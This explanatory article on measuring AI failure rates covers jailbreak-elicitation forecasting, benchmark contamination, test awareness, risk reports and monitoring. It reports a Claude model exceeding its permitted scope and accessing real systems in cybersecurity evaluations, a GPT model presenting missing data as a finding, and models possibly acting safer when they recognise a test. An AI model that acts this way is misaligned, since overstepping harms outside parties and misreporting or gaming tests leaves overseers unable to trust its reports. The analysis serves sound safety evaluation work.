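For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues used a language model to write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the results for larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The table shows their average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale.

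| Quantity forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of requests above a chosen elicitation probability | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 requests | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The new method is clearly better than the baseline, but its average error, a factor of 50, is large for a safety limit. Its forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, so its errors more often lead to unnecessary caution than to false confidence.

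Results were better for larger probabilities. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full responses and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right three quarters of the time about whether it would exceed 50%.

Jones and colleagues also tried requests from users with no bad intentions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that turned a model into, for example, a medical or sales assistant, and asked each assistant multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Where no assistant in the test had more than a 50% chance of choosing the bad option, the forecasts were off by 14 points, against 18 for the baseline. They warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect how it behaves in open-ended work.

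Like ordinary testing, the method relies on the assumption that test requests and future requests come from the same distribution. Suppose one user in 50,000 writes in a mixture of two languages for which the model's training fails. A test of 1,000 requests has a 2% chance of including such a user, and without one the highest scores will not reflect the problem. The testers must also specify the harmful behaviour in advance and have an easy way to recognise it.

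The largest sets in the experiments were at most about three orders of magnitude bigger than the tests, while going from 1,000 requests to 1.2 billion is an increase of about six. Jones and colleagues think their forecasts could extend that far, since the line only has to be a little longer on a logarithmic plot, but checking this would take millions to billions of requests. Their method therefore seems most useful as a warning. A forecast of frequent failures is a good reason to delay a release, but a forecast of no failures is weak evidence that the failure rate stays within a limit of one in a million.

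### Leaked questions and practised ones

Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks with a standard way of grading the responses. Many benchmarks are public, so their questions and even their answers can end up in the vast amounts of internet text that developers train models on, a problem researchers call contamination.

Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions, and a model could answer 60% of them without having seen them before. If 100 of the questions leaked into the training data and the model memorised their answers, it will get those 100 right and 240 of the others, for a score of 68%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 5.5 points at 95% confidence, so a tester would conclude that the true accuracy is above 62%. The conclusion is wrong because the error on the leaked questions is training error, which the tester has counted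 as test error.

Researchers can look for leaks by rewriting the questions, such as by changing the names and numbers in an arithmetic problem. In the example, the score would fall from 68% to 60%. A fall alone doesn't prove that questions leaked, since the rewritten questions may be harder, as the newer ImageNet photographs were. Researchers can make the check fairer by also rewriting questions that were still unpublished when the developer collected its training data. If rewriting lowers accuracy only on the older questions, leakage is the likelier explanation.

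Rewriting a benchmark's questions doesn't help if the developer trained the model on thousands of similar exercises. The model may then solve any arithmetic problem of that type and still be poor at the work the benchmark was meant to represent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a pupil for an entrance exam. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, sees the same problem with benchmarks of good behaviour, where it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only better at the benchmark.

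Benchmarks are often faulty or poorly documented. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed eight in October 2026. It verified one, found flaws in three, and had too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Two models with similar scores

Epoch combines many benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The two models have different strengths despite their similar totals. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167.

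To see how well test scores predict performance on real work, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research. People graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. In October, the two leading models each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues stress that this still counts as failing, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if an employee had submitted it.

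The same data give a failure rate of 35% if each requirement counts as a test, and 100% if each task does. An employer who wants to hand over a task needs the second figure, but it comes from only 11 tasks. A model that could complete 20% of such tasks acceptably would still have about a 9% chance of failing all 11.

One failure shows how hard grading can be. GPT-6 Astra designed an experiment on other models with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Anyone who read only the conclusion could easily have accepted it.

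Epoch repeated the study in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied on the index. The models also tended to prefer their own output to better work by people, so they may be poor judges in reliability tests.

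When researchers retested image classifiers on new photographs, accuracy fell but the ranking held. By contrast, two language models that were nearly equal on one collection of tests were far apart on another, and a different mixture of tasks may favour the other model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields including finance, law and chip design, though they considered it bad at software engineering. Each ranking depends on the operational profile the testers chose, and a company whose work resembles neither collection would have to test the models on its own tasks.

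Chance may also account for part of the 17 points. Suppose the difference between the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. With 11 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference would run from about 0 to 34 points.

Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This keeps the study difficult enough to be informative, but the average then describes the work models still can't do rather than all of Epoch's work. The same happens when any benchmark drops its solved questions.

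### When a model recognises a test

A runway sign detector responds to the pixels of an image in the same way whether an engineer is testing it or a pilot is relying on it. A language model, however, can detect clues in the text that it is being tested. If it behaves differently as a result, its test results don't show how it will behave in ordinary use.

Suppose a model recognises a share a of all tests and never fails in those. In real use, where it doesn't believe that anyone is testing it, it fails at the same rate as in the tests it did not recognise. Then

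failure rate in use = failure rate in tests / (1 − a).

If the model recognises 90% of the tests (a = 90%), the failure rate in use is ten times the measured rate. Of 3 million failure-free tests, only 300,000 would be informative, and they would support an upper limit of 1 failure in 100,000 requests instead of 1 in a million. At 1.2 billion requests a week, that limit allows at most 12,000 failures a week instead of 1,200. If the model recognises every test, no number of tests can establish anything about its behaviour in use.

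This is a form of distribution shift that is unusually hard to correct. A hospital can correct for different patients by testing the model on its own records, but a developer has to make a test so realistic that the model can't distinguish it from real use, and then find out whether this worked. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, had made this its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report in March.

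In a test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off Claude Mythos 5's cybersecurity safeguards, deliberately gave it internet access, and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%).

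Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the evaluation. Suppose a newer model stayed within the permitted scope in all 43 runs. If training explains the change, the result supports a rate of scope violations below 7% in similar work, but if awareness explains it, the old rate of 21% might still apply whenever the model believes the work is real.

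A model can also mistake real use for a test. In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to it. Behaviour that would have been harmless in a simulation had real victims, so developers can't ignore what a model does in what appears to be a simulation.

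### A low risk that depends on limited ability

Nobody can measure a failure rate for catastrophes, so developers of general-purpose models argue from several kinds of evidence. Anthropic publishes such arguments as risk reports. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that conflict with their developers' intentions. By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for this kind of risk to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

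In its August argument, Anthropic claims that its models probably don't have strong hidden abilities, that the forms of misalignment it knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere would very probably have been discovered. It also expects its safeguards to prevent most of the catastrophes that known problems could cause, but is less sure that these safeguards would work against a pervasive problem it had failed to find.

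Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

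The review also has limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company had the right to veto publication or redact passages, though it did neither.

It matters why a risk is low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, a 1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% risk of catastrophe. If the next model is much more capable and the chance that it could cause a catastrophe if misaligned rises to 50%, the overall risk rises 50-fold to 2.5%, even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse.

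An argument that relies on a model's limited ability applies only to models of about that ability. Similarly, a missed runway sign counted as minor only while pilots were also looking for it. The argument can be sound, but someone has to check it again for each more capable model.

Language models are becoming harder to test. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether models can automate research and development have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to show what they can't do. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

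These ratings are also hard to compare with a limit on a failure rate, because "low" doesn't specify a rate. Aviation engineers can at least dispute whether a failure rate is above or below 1 in 100,000 flight hours. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised claims that outsiders could verify.

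### Watching the model in use

Monitoring avoids one problem with testing because it uses real requests at their real frequencies. Suppose a developer checks a random 1% of 1.2 billion weekly requests. A failure that affects one request in a million will appear about 12 times a week among the 12 million responses checked. A failure that affects one in a billion will appear in the sample about once in 83 weeks.

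Jones and colleagues suggest combining monitoring with forecasts. A developer could track the highest elicitation probability among recent requests, add it to the fitted line's data and estimate how much longer the service can run at low risk. This would also make the forecasts less vulnerable to distribution shift, since the data would keep up with how people use the model. They have not tested this extension on a live service.

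Even a very large search of past records can leave the failure rate unclear. Anthropic first looked through about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents described above. It missed the fourth because Anthropic had overlooked another set of transcripts with internet access. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

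Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of 1 in 47,000, about 2,500 times the rate of four in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into a real system, so the second rate is weak evidence of what would happen with internet access. A failure rate from monitoring should be calculated over the occasions on which the failure could have happened.

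Monitoring also finds many failures only after they have done harm. If a developer takes two weeks to notice and correct a failure that affects one request in a million, about 2,400 people will have received the bad response. This may be acceptable for wrong cooking times, but not for a break-in at a hospital. For irreversible failures, a monitor has to block the response or action before it takes effect, and the safety argument then has to include how often the monitor misses a failure.

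A weakness can still cause harm after testing has revealed it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the cybersecurity incidents partly to two tendencies of its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both in documents it published with earlier models.
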